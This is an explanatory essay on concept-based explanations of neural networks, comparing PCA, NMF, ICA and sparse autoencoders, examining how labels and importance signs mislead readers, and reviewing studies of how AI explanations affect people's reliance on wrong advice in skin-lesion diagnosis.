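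Describing any input also requires every component. Each of the four images contains either eyes or a mouth, but all of them have non-zero positions on both components. This is a small nuisance with two components, but with fifty, a reader would have to combine fifty positive and negative contributions for every input.

Finally, PCA can leave out a concept even if the classifier relies on it. In an example from Fel and colleagues, every image in a set of dogs shows a head, so the head activation barely varies and contributes almost nothing to any component. This is mainly a danger for methods that analyse one class at a time, such as those of Fel and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. *ConSim* analyses all classes together, so dental words vary between the dentist and professor classes and can appear in a component.

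NMF with two concepts returns exactly "eyes" and "mouth" from the four images. K-means with two groups puts its centres at (3, 0) and (0, 3), which point in the right directions, but it can assign an image at (3, 3) to only one of them. The example is easy for NMF because some images have only eyes and others have only mouths. If all the images had activations like (3, 1) and (1, 3), several pairs of non-negative concepts would rebuild them perfectly, and NMF would not favour the pair a person would choose.

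### Directions that change with the sample

Without centring, SVD has no unique first direction for the same four images. The squared eye activations add up to 20, as do the squared mouth activations, and no image has both, so every direction captures exactly half of the total. A small change to one image can then determine the first direction, even though the network stays the same. Changing the second image from (4, 0) to (4.1, 0) makes the first direction "eyes", while changing the fourth from (0, 4) to (0, 4.1) instead makes it "mouth". If the only change is to give the second image a faint mouth, (4, 0.1), the first direction becomes a nearly equal mixture of the two.

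PCA behaves in the same way whenever two components have nearly equal variance. The algebra behind this is short. If UVᵀ rebuilds the activations and R is any rotation, then

(UR)(VR)ᵀ = URRᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ,

so the rotated concepts rebuild the activations equally well. Reconstruction can identify the space that the concepts span but not the individual concepts within it. PCA settles the matter by ordering directions by variance, and that order means little when the variances are close. Williams and Linderman call this the rotation problem, and show a set of time series built from three components for which the NMF solution is unique apart from the order of the components, while the PCA solution is not.

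To measure how much this matters in practice, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from the penultimate layers of three image classifiers (EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2) for ten ImageNet classes. They tested stability by repeating the extraction on different subsets of 1,000 images, pairing the concepts that matched best and comparing their directions. Each cell below gives the values for the three classifiers in the order listed above.

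| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Instability across subsets (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Distance between the distributions of real and rebuilt activations (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
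| Distance of rebuilt activations from the nearest real ones (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

The sparsity figures make sense only as the share of concepts with a value of zero, although Fel and colleagues define sparsity as the share that are nonzero. K-means uses one concept per image, so a score of 0.95 corresponds to 19 unused concepts out of 20.

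PCA reconstructs best on all three networks, as the theorem requires, but its lead over NMF is only 0.02 or 0.03. Its concepts are about two and a half times as unstable as NMF's, and every concept is active on every image. The evidence against PCA is weaker on the two measures of realism. Its rebuilt activations always lie furthest from real ones, though by only 0.01 on MobileNetV2, and it matches the overall distribution best on ResNet50.

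Some of the instability may be harmless. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so "eyes minus mouth" from one subset can come out as "mouth minus eyes" from another. Unless the comparison ignored sign, such flips would raise PCA's instability score without changing what the component measures. Instability also can't directly reduce simulation accuracy, because a simulator gets only one version of the concepts. But it could lead a developer who compares explanations of the same model from two samples to mistake the difference for a change in the model.

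### Structure that the data do not contain

PCA can also return patterns that appear in none of the inputs. The neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn applied PCA to signals that were smooth or shifted in time, and the components oscillated even when the signals did not (discussed in Dyer and Kording, 2023, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*).

The cause is easiest to see in an idealised case where many recordings each contain a single bump of the same shape at a random moment, and the end of each recording is joined to its beginning so that no moment is special. The covariance between two moments then depends only on the gap between them, so the components are sine and cosine waves, whatever the shape of the bump. Anyone who looked only at the components would think that the system had a rhythm, even though each recording has just one bump.

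The sine and cosine at each frequency also have equal variance, so PCA can't determine where a wave starts. This is the rotation problem again. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the corresponding result for physical systems on a regular grid with the same statistics at every point. The components correspond to the grid's natural waves, and their variances correspond to the Fourier transform of the data, which gives the strength of each wave.

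These phantom waves probably don't explain the results with readers. The activations for a biography in *ConSim* are a single list with no order in time or space. Zhang and colleagues analysed image networks but treated the activations at each position in an image as a separate data point, so their components could not form waves across the image.

The more general lesson does apply to concept explanations, because PCA uses only the average and the covariance of the data. Data sets that share these have the same components, however much they differ otherwise. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three data sets: one oval cloud of points, several overlapping clouds at an angle to one another, and the outline of a dinosaur. Similarly, "eyes minus mouth" could come from images that contain either eyes or a mouth, as in the example, or from images in which every face has both and one grows as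 the other shrinks, and users can't tell which from the component alone.

### Comparisons with sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder directly addresses the problem of concepts being spread over every input. Two studies from 2026 compare its features with principal components in scientific models, where researchers can use measurements or maps to check independently what a feature represents.

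Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite data for each ten-metre square of land in 64 numbers. They sorted the classes in existing maps into 20 groups, such as water and cropland, and checked which groups each feature could pick out. A feature counted as aligned with a group if it ranked a square from one of the group's classes above a square from elsewhere in at least 65% of random pairs. They also counted features that ranked the pairs in reverse.

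The median principal component was aligned with 9 of the 20 groups, barely more specific than the model's raw numbers, which had a median of 12. Among the features of one sparse autoencoder, 80% were aligned with no group and only 8% with exactly one.

A control experiment weakens the result further. Benson and colleagues trained another autoencoder with random, fixed concept directions, so it could learn only when to use them, and 89% of its features were aligned with at most one group. A feature that is zero on most squares can't reach the 65% threshold unless it is active on about 30% of the group's squares, and the average feature was active on only 1.6% of all squares. The low counts therefore came largely from sparsity, whether or not the directions had any meaning.

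Learning the directions did improve reconstruction. With an average of 16 active features per square, the trained autoencoders with a fixed budget of active features explained about 97% of the variance, the random autoencoder 78%, and the first 16 principal components 70%. This is consistent with the Eckart-Young theorem, which compares sets of directions that stay the same for every input. The autoencoder can use a different subset of its 1,024 directions for each square.

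The other comparison comes from *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026), which studied a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. Some of the model's inputs are mostly clean pulses, and others are mostly auxiliary pulses, which are more likely to be noise. A sparse autoencoder had separate features for the two kinds of input, but PCA combined them in its tenth component, much as it combined eyes and mouths.

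The sparse features had weaknesses too. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained the autoencoder four times from different random starting points. The feature for bright, clean events passed all their checks in three of the four runs, but the feature for auxiliary events passed them all in only one.

The bright, clean feature also had almost no influence on the model's output. Setting it to zero raised the average error in the predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated features. Removing another feature, which was active on most events and failed the tests for a clear meaning, raised the error by 11 to 15 degrees. A reader trying to predict this model's output would have learned little from the feature that was easiest to name. Sparsity can make concepts more specific than principal components, but like variance, it does not select for what the model uses.

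### Which property is to blame?

Poché and colleagues suggest that positivity and sparsity may explain why some decompositions did better than others in *ConSim*. They did not vary either property by itself, so the experiment did not isolate either as a cause. Comparing what each decomposition requires narrows the possible explanations a little. The table lists the methods by overall rank.

| Decomposition | Perpendicular directions | Uncorrelated positions | Non-negative | Sparse |
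|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | No | No | Yes | Often, as a side effect |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | No | Usually | Yes |
| ICA | No | Yes | No | Not required |
| Raw neurons | Yes | No | Only in some task models | Not required |
| PCA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SVD | Yes | Yes, measured from zero | No | No |

Positivity can't be necessary, because ICA has two-ended concepts and did as well as the sparse autoencoder. Two-ended concepts are sometimes exactly right. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) found this in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, using artificial filters that respond to stripes. The filters differed in three known ways: the spacing of the stripes, their angle, and whether dark came before light. ICA recovered all three, while PCA missed the angle. "Dark before light" and "light before dark" are opposites, so a two-ended axis describes them well.

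The test was probably unfair to the method, so NMF's failure to recover any of the three properties is weak evidence that positivity can be a handicap. Dey and colleagues moved along each concept and generated images to match the direction of the resulting activations but not their size. If the other concepts stay at zero, moving along one NMF concept changes the size of the activations but not their direction, so nothing would make the images change. Dey and colleagues also did the judging themselves, knowing which properties to look for, and they warn of confirmation bias.

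Perpendicular directions can't be the whole explanation either, because raw neurons are also perpendicular to one another and they ranked above PCA. Uncorrelated positions can't be the whole explanation, since ICA has those too. PCA and SVD are the only methods in the table that require both. Together, the two requirements mean that the covariance alone determines every direction, provided that no two variances are equal. Other information in the data, such as how often a property is completely absent, then can't influence the concepts. This explanation fits the ranking, but nobody has tested it.

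Poché and colleagues suspect that PCA and SVD pack too much information into too few directions, and the comparison with ICA also helps examine this idea. Standard ICA runs PCA, then rescales and rotates the result, so with the same number of concepts, the two methods keep the same information and differ only in how they divide it. If packing is the problem, it must come from how PCA divides the information. PCA's first direction captures as much variance as any single direction can, which was 91% in the example. However, *ConSim* chose the number of concepts separately for each method, so its PCA and ICA explanations may also have kept different information.

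A cleaner experiment would start from PCA and rotate its directions within the space they span until each input had large values on only a few. The total information, the number of concepts and the labelling method would stay the same, so whether simulators did better with the rotated directions would show whether the choice of axes was at fault.

The geometry gives reasons to expect PCA concepts to be hard to use, but it does not predict that they would rank above no explanation on biographies and last on IMDB reviews.

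### Where principal components remain useful

Most of these faults concern individual components, which many uses of PCA do not require anyone to interpret. A researcher who wants to compress activations, or to find how many dimensions they effectively occupy, needs only the space that the components span, and PCA finds the best such space for a fixed number of directions. PCA also makes it easy to try different numbers of directions, because adding an eleventh component leaves the first ten unchanged, whereas NMF recomputes all its concepts.

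Individual components can have a clear meaning when the data meet PCA's assumptions. Dyer and Kording note that if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, PCA extracts all their structure, because uncorrelated Gaussian quantities are also independent. Fel and colleagues add that perpendicular directions may suit an analysis of all classes at once better than an analysis of a single class, since the last layers of a network tend to push the classes apart.

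PCA can also help check another method's results. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues took the tenth component as evidence that the contrast between clean and auxiliary events was present in the neutrino model and was not a product of their autoencoder. The component mixed the two kinds of event, but this did not matter for the check because the researchers had already separated them by other means.

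## How labels and importance scores turn a direction into a false statement

A concept explanation describes a direction in a few words and uses a symbol to show its effect on a class. Readers combine the two into a statement such as "words about scholarship count against dentist". That statement can be false even when the decomposition found a useful direction, because the words may describe the direction badly or the symbol may misrepresent how the model uses it. A direction that mixes several properties, as principal components often do, is especially hard to label in a few words.

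### Three ways to name a direction

The simplest labels in *ConSim* are the five words that activate a concept most and the five that activate it least. To find them, Poché and colleagues pass each reasonably frequent word in the dataset through the task model and record how strongly it activates the concept. Their formula treats each word as a complete input, but the classifier learned from whole texts, so "patel" alone may affect it differently from "patel" in a paragraph about a clinic. For some datasets, they also used fragments of texts, split at punctuation marks, as input to the decomposition, which should reduce this difference.

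The list omits the activations, so a reader can't tell whether the fifth word activates the concept almost as strongly as the first or hardly at all. Some of the lists are also very odd, including these four from the prompt printed in the paper, which uses NMF, the decomposition that ranked first.

| Concept | Five strongest words | Occupations with a "+" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | surgeon, neurosurgery, surgery, surgeons, surgical | Surgeon |
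| 1 | (blank), paris, mit, france, vincent | Surgeon, physician |
| 3 | faith, elizabeth, henry, kelly, london | Teacher |
| 13 | resolution, perception, globalization, welcome, impaction | Professor |

Anyone who takes the second row at face value will expect a mention of Paris to move the model towards "surgeon". The model may have learned that association from an accident of its training data. But concept 1 may instead respond to a pattern across whole biographies that no single word expresses, in which case the listed words are only the closest matches.

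A second method matches concepts to a prepared list of labels. OpenAI's language model GPT o1 proposes labels for the task and writes sentences to represent each one. Each concept then gets the label whose sentences activate it most strongly on average. If the averages are 0.31 for "dentistry", 0.30 for "hospital work" and 0.05 for "law", the concept is labeled "dentistry", and the reader doesn't see that "hospital work" scored almost the same. The rule has no minimum score, so a concept that fits nothing on the list still gets a label. The rule is also based only on high activation, so the negative end of a two-ended concept gets no name, and "eyes minus mouth" would be labeled "eyes".

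In the third method, researchers show a language model the examples that activate a concept most strongly and ask it to describe what they share. This method is the most popular in research on the internals of language models, but it costs much more per concept. The description also depends only on those examples, so it can miss what the concept does in the many texts that activate it moderately.

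The more elaborate labels did not help the simulators. *ConSim* compared top words with prepared labels on concepts from NMF, ICA and the sparse autoencoder. Top words ranked first on all four datasets and on four of the five task models, and prepared labels were ahead only on T5. Poché and colleagues write that prepared labels did worse than no explanation on half of the datasets, but their table of ranks shows this only for the IMDB reviews. The choice of label also changed how the decompositions ranked. Raw neurons ranked fourth with top words but tied for first with NMF and the sparse autoencoder with prepared labels.

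In their 2026 replication, Poché and colleagues compared top words with labels written by a language model, using Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator. Top words gave significantly higher simulation accuracy in five of six prompt types. Label leakage, where a top word such as "dentist" reveals which occupation "Class_0" stands for, is unlikely to be the main reason. Three of those five prompt types showed the real class names, so the top words had no hidden names to reveal. The sixth, where the difference was not significant, had anonymous classes and no learning examples, and leakage should help most under those conditions. Poché and colleagues caution that a higher score need not mean a better explanation, and people may find a short phrase easier to use than five separate words.

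### Labels that fit only the data they came from

Each of these methods bases its label on a limited set of words or texts, which can make the label misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that some neurons in BERT, a language model from Google, appeared to encode a single, simple concept but actually encoded something far more complex. The same was true of linear combinations of neurons, the class of directions that includes principal components. They trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the texts researchers use, since common collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences.

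The "eyes plus mouth" component from the previous section shows how a label can be false. Suppose one researcher has only close-ups of eyes and another has only close-ups of mouths. Each labels the component after the images with the highest values, so the first calls it "eyes" and the second calls it "mouths". Each label fits its own collection perfectly, and more examples from that collection would only confirm it. But a reader who relies on the label "eyes" will wrongly expect the component to have a low value for a photograph of a mouth.

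Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing a label on several datasets. They distinguish directions that keep their meaning everywhere from those that have a clear meaning only within one dataset or one region of the activation space. *ConSim* is less exposed to this problem when it uses top words, because the concepts, labels and test inputs then come from the same dataset. Its prepared labels depend on sentences that GPT o1 wrote, so a label could fit those sentences but fail on the dataset's texts.

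The problem remains when people supply the labels. Some methods explain a classifier with a "probe" dataset, a separate collection of images in which people have marked objects such as beds and dogs. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied three such methods to the same classifier, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ran each method with two probe datasets, first with 19,733 images from ADE20k and then with 10,103 from Pascal.

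The first method uses a logistic regression to predict the classifier's output from the marked objects. These are the objects with the largest coefficients for three of the scenes.

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
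| Tree farm | Tree, hedge, land, path, pole | Tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

The second method, NetDissect, names individual neurons after the objects they respond to. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for instance, was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether such neurons respond to both objects by checking the name from one dataset against the other, and the match usually fell below the method's own threshold.

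The third method, TCAV, learns a direction for each object. The two directions for the same object were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 across 32 objects, where 1 would mean identical directions. Both directions still usually detected their object well, and a space with hundreds of dimensions can contain many directions that separate rooms with a visible ceiling from rooms without one. But importance scores computed along these directions may differ.

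Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the differences come from how often objects appear in each dataset. Dogs are in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

They also question whether a classifier could have used the named objects. Using another network's features, they measured how reliably a simple model could detect each object, and compared the results with the classifier's own scores for scenes. On a measure that adjusts for how rare each item is, the median was 7.6% for objects and 37.5% for scenes. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, while the objects in their explanation scored 39.9% (toilets), 18.8% (showers), 12.6% (countertops), 11.1% (bathtubs) and 9.6% (screen doors). A reader would infer that the classifier detects a bathtub and uses it to identify the room as a bathroom, which is doubtful if bathtubs are so much harder to detect than bathrooms.

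### From a gradient to a plus sign

The importance score starts out accurate. In the simplest case, the part of the task model after the concepts is linear, so that the score for class c is

score(c) = constant + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₖuₖ,

where uᵢ is the activation of concept i and wᵢ is its weight for that class. The gradient of the score with respect to uᵢ is wᵢ, so gradient times input gives wᵢuᵢ, which is exactly what the concept adds to the score. Fel and colleagues proved that this method is optimal at the penultimate layer, where *ConSim* applies it. With PCA, the constant includes the score of the average input, so the importances describe only departures from the average.

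Information disappears at each step between this product and the symbol on the page.

| Step | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|
| Multiply activation by gradient | Which end of a two-ended concept was active |
| Combine all texts that the model assigns to a class | How much the importance varies from text to text |
| Divide by the total absolute importance | Whether the concepts moved the score a lot or a little |
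| Hide shares below 5% | The combined effect of many small contributions |
| Replace each share with one of four signs | The difference between a share of 0.05 and one of 0.29 |

The first step can reverse the meaning of a label. Suppose a concept has scholarly words at its positive end and clinical words at its negative end, and its weight for "dentist" is −0.5. A typical dentist's biography lies at the clinical end, with an activation of −2, so the concept's importance is (−2) × (−0.5) = +1. The prompt would list the scholarly words as "aligned" with the concept and give the concept a "+" for dentist. Most readers would conclude that scholarly words favour "dentist", when they count against it.

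PCA, SVD and ICA concepts can cause this confusion because their activations can be negative, unlike those of NMF concepts. ICA did well in *ConSim*, so the ambiguity can't be enough on its own to ruin an explanation. Nobody has measured how often it misleads a simulator.

The 5% threshold can leave out most of a class's total importance. The absolute shares for a class add up to 1, so no more than 20 concepts can reach the threshold, although Poché and colleagues extracted as many as 500 and often found that a high number worked best. Even in the printed prompt, which uses only 20 concepts, attorney, journalist, nurse, photographer and psychologist each have only one mark, a "+". A "+" means a share below 0.3, so more than 70% of the total importance is missing for each of these five occupations.

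The concepts an explanation leaves out can outweigh the ones it shows. If one concept has a share of −0.10 and thirty others have +0.03 each, a reader who is shown only the largest share sees a negative number, although the shares add up to 0.80 in favour of the class.

Counting the plus and minus signs can also mislead. Two concepts with shares of 0.06 each and one with −0.29 appear as two pluses and a minus, but their sum is −0.17. Poché and colleagues chose signs because language models compare numbers badly, and in preliminary tests signs worked better than numbers or words such as "high" and "low". Their 2026 prompts instead use phrases such as "highly supportive". Scores rose in eight of ten prompt types, but the new prompts also changed the layout and asked about one text at a time, so the phrases may not have caused the improvement.

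In the printed *ConSim* prompt, one concept has opposite signs for the same class. The task model answered "surgeon" for a biography that mentions a man's genetic condition. Concept 9, which contains the surgical words, has a "−" in that biography's list of contributions but a "+" for surgeon overall. NMF activations can't be negative, so in a linear model a concept's sign for a given class would be the same for every text. Either the model has a non-linear step after the concepts, or the local sign refers to something other than the score for "surgeon". The prompt doesn't specify which, and a simulator could easily learn the wrong rule from this example.

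### Dentist, physician, surgeon

The case from the 2026 replication mentioned earlier involves both labels and signs. The simulator had to choose between dentist, physician and surgeon, which Poché and colleagues picked because the task model often confuses them. The table gives the first important concept that the prompt displayed for each occupation.

| Occupation | SVD | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
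| Dentist | Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty (opposed) | D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified (supportive) |
| Physician | Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty (supportive) | Hematology/Oncology, hospital/clinic, patient-centered, preventative (supportive) |
| Surgeon | None displayed | medicine/transfusion-free, hospital/clinic, medical-surgical, therapeutic (supportive) |

SVD's concept may reflect real patterns in the data and the task model. Poché and colleagues fitted the decomposition to biographies from all 28 occupations in the dataset, including professors, so a direction that separates academics from everyone else could easily become prominent. The task model may also associate academic posts with physicians more than with dentists.

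Even so, these entries are of little use for this choice. They give no positive sign of a dentist and nothing about surgeons, and they would lead a reader to expect "physician" for a dentist who teaches at a university. The word "opposed" is also ambiguous, because SVD concepts have two ends. If dentists' biographies lie at the negative end, a negative importance means that the weight is positive, so scholarly words raise the score for "dentist".

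But SVD tied with the sparse autoencoder at 0.712 on these occupations, so a bad label doesn't necessarily lower the score when the class names are visible.

### Faithfulness tests that ignore the importance scores

Some common faithfulness tests can't catch a wrong importance score because they don't use the scores. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja examined how such tests get from an explanation back to the model's output. The test that Zhang and colleagues used for their NMF method, ICE, rebuilds the activations from the concepts and feeds them to the original final layer, without using the importance scores. ConceptSHAP's test trains a small neural network to do the rebuilding, and it doesn't use the scores either.

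Kumar and Ahuja argue that a reader should be able to follow the route from the explanation back to the output. Their measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's activation by its importance for a class and adds up the products. It then compares the resulting class probabilities with the model's. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. If the model's probabilities are 0.9 for "dentist" and 0.1 for "surgeon", and the explanation's are 0.6 and 0.4, the error is (0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.3.

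To compare the tests, they built three explanations of an image classifier, knowing in advance how the explanations ranked in quality. The first used the weights of the classifier's own final layer, so it was perfect. The second used the same directions with random importances, and the third used random directions and random importances. The percentages are how often the output rebuilt from the explanation had the same top class as the classifier's output.

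| Explanation | ICE test | ConceptSHAP test | SURF | SURF probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random directions and importances | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The ICE test gave random importances a perfect score, and the ConceptSHAP test scored the entirely random explanation higher than the perfect one. Zhang and colleagues found that predictions rebuilt from PCA concepts were the closest to the originals, but that result is about the directions and does not include any importance scores a reader would see.

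In the second row, the importance scores were noise, yet the top class stayed the same 97.5% of the time because each class kept its own correct direction. Simulation accuracy counts only whether a reader names the right class, so high simulation accuracy is weak evidence that the importance scores are right.

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to test seven published methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class.

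| Method | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO (uses SVD) | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT (uses NMF) | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE (uses NMF) | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

MCD and HU-MCD represent a concept by several directions, which lets them capture more of the model with the same number of concepts. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. CDISCO, the SVD method, did worst here, but SVD may not be the cause, since CDISCO also computes importance in its own way. On a second task, predicting face attributes, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had larger errors than CDISCO.

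SURF may also overstate the error of some methods. If a method doubled all its importance scores, the SURF error would change, but a reader comparing concepts with one another would learn the same things. A difference in overall scale can't explain the whole result, though, because Kumar and Ahuja also checked whether the explanations put the classes in the same order as the classifier, which doesn't depend on scale. The best correlation was 0.366, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

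### How many concepts a person can use

Even a correct label and importance score do not help a reader who can't recognise the concept in a new input. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each saw ten photographs. Three groups received a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see in each photograph. The screen then added up the resulting scores for four possible scenes. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

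| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Accuracy in predicting the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, accuracy is the share of photographs where the highest-scoring scene matched the classifier's answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation gives the right answer when someone ticks every concept correctly. A participant who made no mistakes would therefore have scored 100%, and the loss of about 35 points comes entirely from people missing concepts or ticking absent ones. A reader of an ordinary concept explanation would also have to calculate the scores herself.

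The concept groups did only slightly better than the group with example images. If the four groups were about equal in size, the largest gap, 4.8 points, has a standard error of about seven points, so it could easily be due to chance. Because every group received some explanation, the experiment can't show whether the concepts did harm.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit rests mainly on people's preferences, since 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Going from 8 to 32 concepts barely changed how accurately people predicted the classifier, but recognition fell by 15 points and the time per photograph more than doubled.

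## How explanations lead people to accept wrong advice

Someone who shows an AI a photograph of a mole has to decide whether to believe its verdict. An explanation can make her more willing to believe it, whether the explanation consists of concepts, a heatmap or a paragraph of prose. That helps her when the AI is right, but it also makes her more likely to accept wrong advice, an error researchers call overreliance. Much of the evidence that explanations make decisions worse concerns overreliance.

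### How acceptance determines accuracy

Consider a question with two possible answers, and let p be the AI's accuracy. A person who accepts the AI's answer is right when the AI is right, and a person who rejects it is right when the AI is wrong. Therefore

accuracy = p × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice rejected).

Suppose people accept 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice when they see no explanation, but 85% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice when they see one.

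| AI's accuracy | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76% | 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 30 = 74% | −2 points |
| 90% | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78% | 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 30 = 79.5% | +1.5 points |

The explanation changes people's behaviour in the same way in both rows, but it lowers their accuracy with the weaker AI and raises it with the stronger one. It raises their accuracy by 5 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 30 points when the AI is wrong. If p is the AI's accuracy, the two effects cancel when 5p = 30(1 − p), which gives p = 30 ÷ 35, or about 0.86. In general, the break-even accuracy is the rise in acceptance of wrong advice divided by the sum of the rises in acceptance of right and wrong advice.

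In both rows, the explanation makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong advice shrinks from 40 points to 15. Their accuracy rises in the second row only because they accept more advice from an AI that is usually right, and accepting all of it would raise their accuracy further, to 90%. Even a placebo that raised acceptance of right and wrong advice equally would improve accuracy whenever the AI was right more than half the time. Readers therefore can't tell from overall accuracy alone whether an explanation helped people judge the advice, and the result may reverse with a less accurate AI.

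When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject wrong advice and still be wrong. If people find the right answer only half the time after rejecting wrong advice, the loss in the example halves and the break-even accuracy falls to 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. On a task so hard that people almost never find the answer themselves, accepting wrong advice barely lowers their accuracy. The formula also weights all errors equally, although a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

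### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested advice about skin conditions on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for the published version.

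The lay participants decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two, so p was 0.83 for everyone. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four displays. One gave only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others added a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label as the prediction, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. Everyone also judged the photographs without the AI, and the table shows how much the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

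| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The formula closely reproduces the last column. For written explanations, it gives (10 ÷ 12) × 13.4 − (2 ÷ 12) × 21.1 = 7.7.

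Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The extra loss was significant (p = 0.035). Over all the photographs, people with written explanations gained 2.9 points more than people with the prediction alone, but the overall differences between displays were not significant. If the AI had been right less than 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)), the written explanation would have lowered overall accuracy, provided that people responded to it in the same way. They might not have, since people may become warier of an AI that is often wrong.

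Poor written explanations also persuaded people. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people who saw written explanations gained 11.7 points more than those who saw heatmaps (p = 0.002). The persuasion helped here because the AI was right, but it shows that these readers were not relying on the quality of the argument.

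A wrong explanation can be convincing without inventing anything. In one error, the AI classified an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, and the written explanation matched the mole's shape, colour and border to the standard warning signs. Some of these irregularities were visible. A lay reader could check that the mole looked uneven, but not that harmless moles can look uneven too. Xu and colleagues found few outright hallucinations in the explanations, which more often applied ambiguous criteria to features that were unclear or only partly present. They acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious wording might have persuaded fewer people.

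### Physicians on a harder task

The physicians typed in up to three diagnoses for images of 34 skin conditions. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points. The written explanation raised it by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four displays, but the difference between these two gains was not significant (p = 0.268).

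Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Orson Xu, the lead author, gives a plausible reason in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*: a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

But stable accuracy on this task is weak evidence that physicians resisted wrong advice. A physician who would have been wrong anyway can replace her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's without becoming less accurate. In the mole task, people were right about 70% of the time without help, so their accuracy had room to fall when they accepted wrong advice.

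To separate expertise from difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and more of the students than the physicians were "deferential" (p = 0.037), meaning they gave right answers only when the AI was right. However, someone who ignores the AI but misjudges the same images it does also fits this definition, so a less skilled group would look more deferential even if it relied on the AI no more than the physicians did. The same problem affects their finding that deferential lay participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%).

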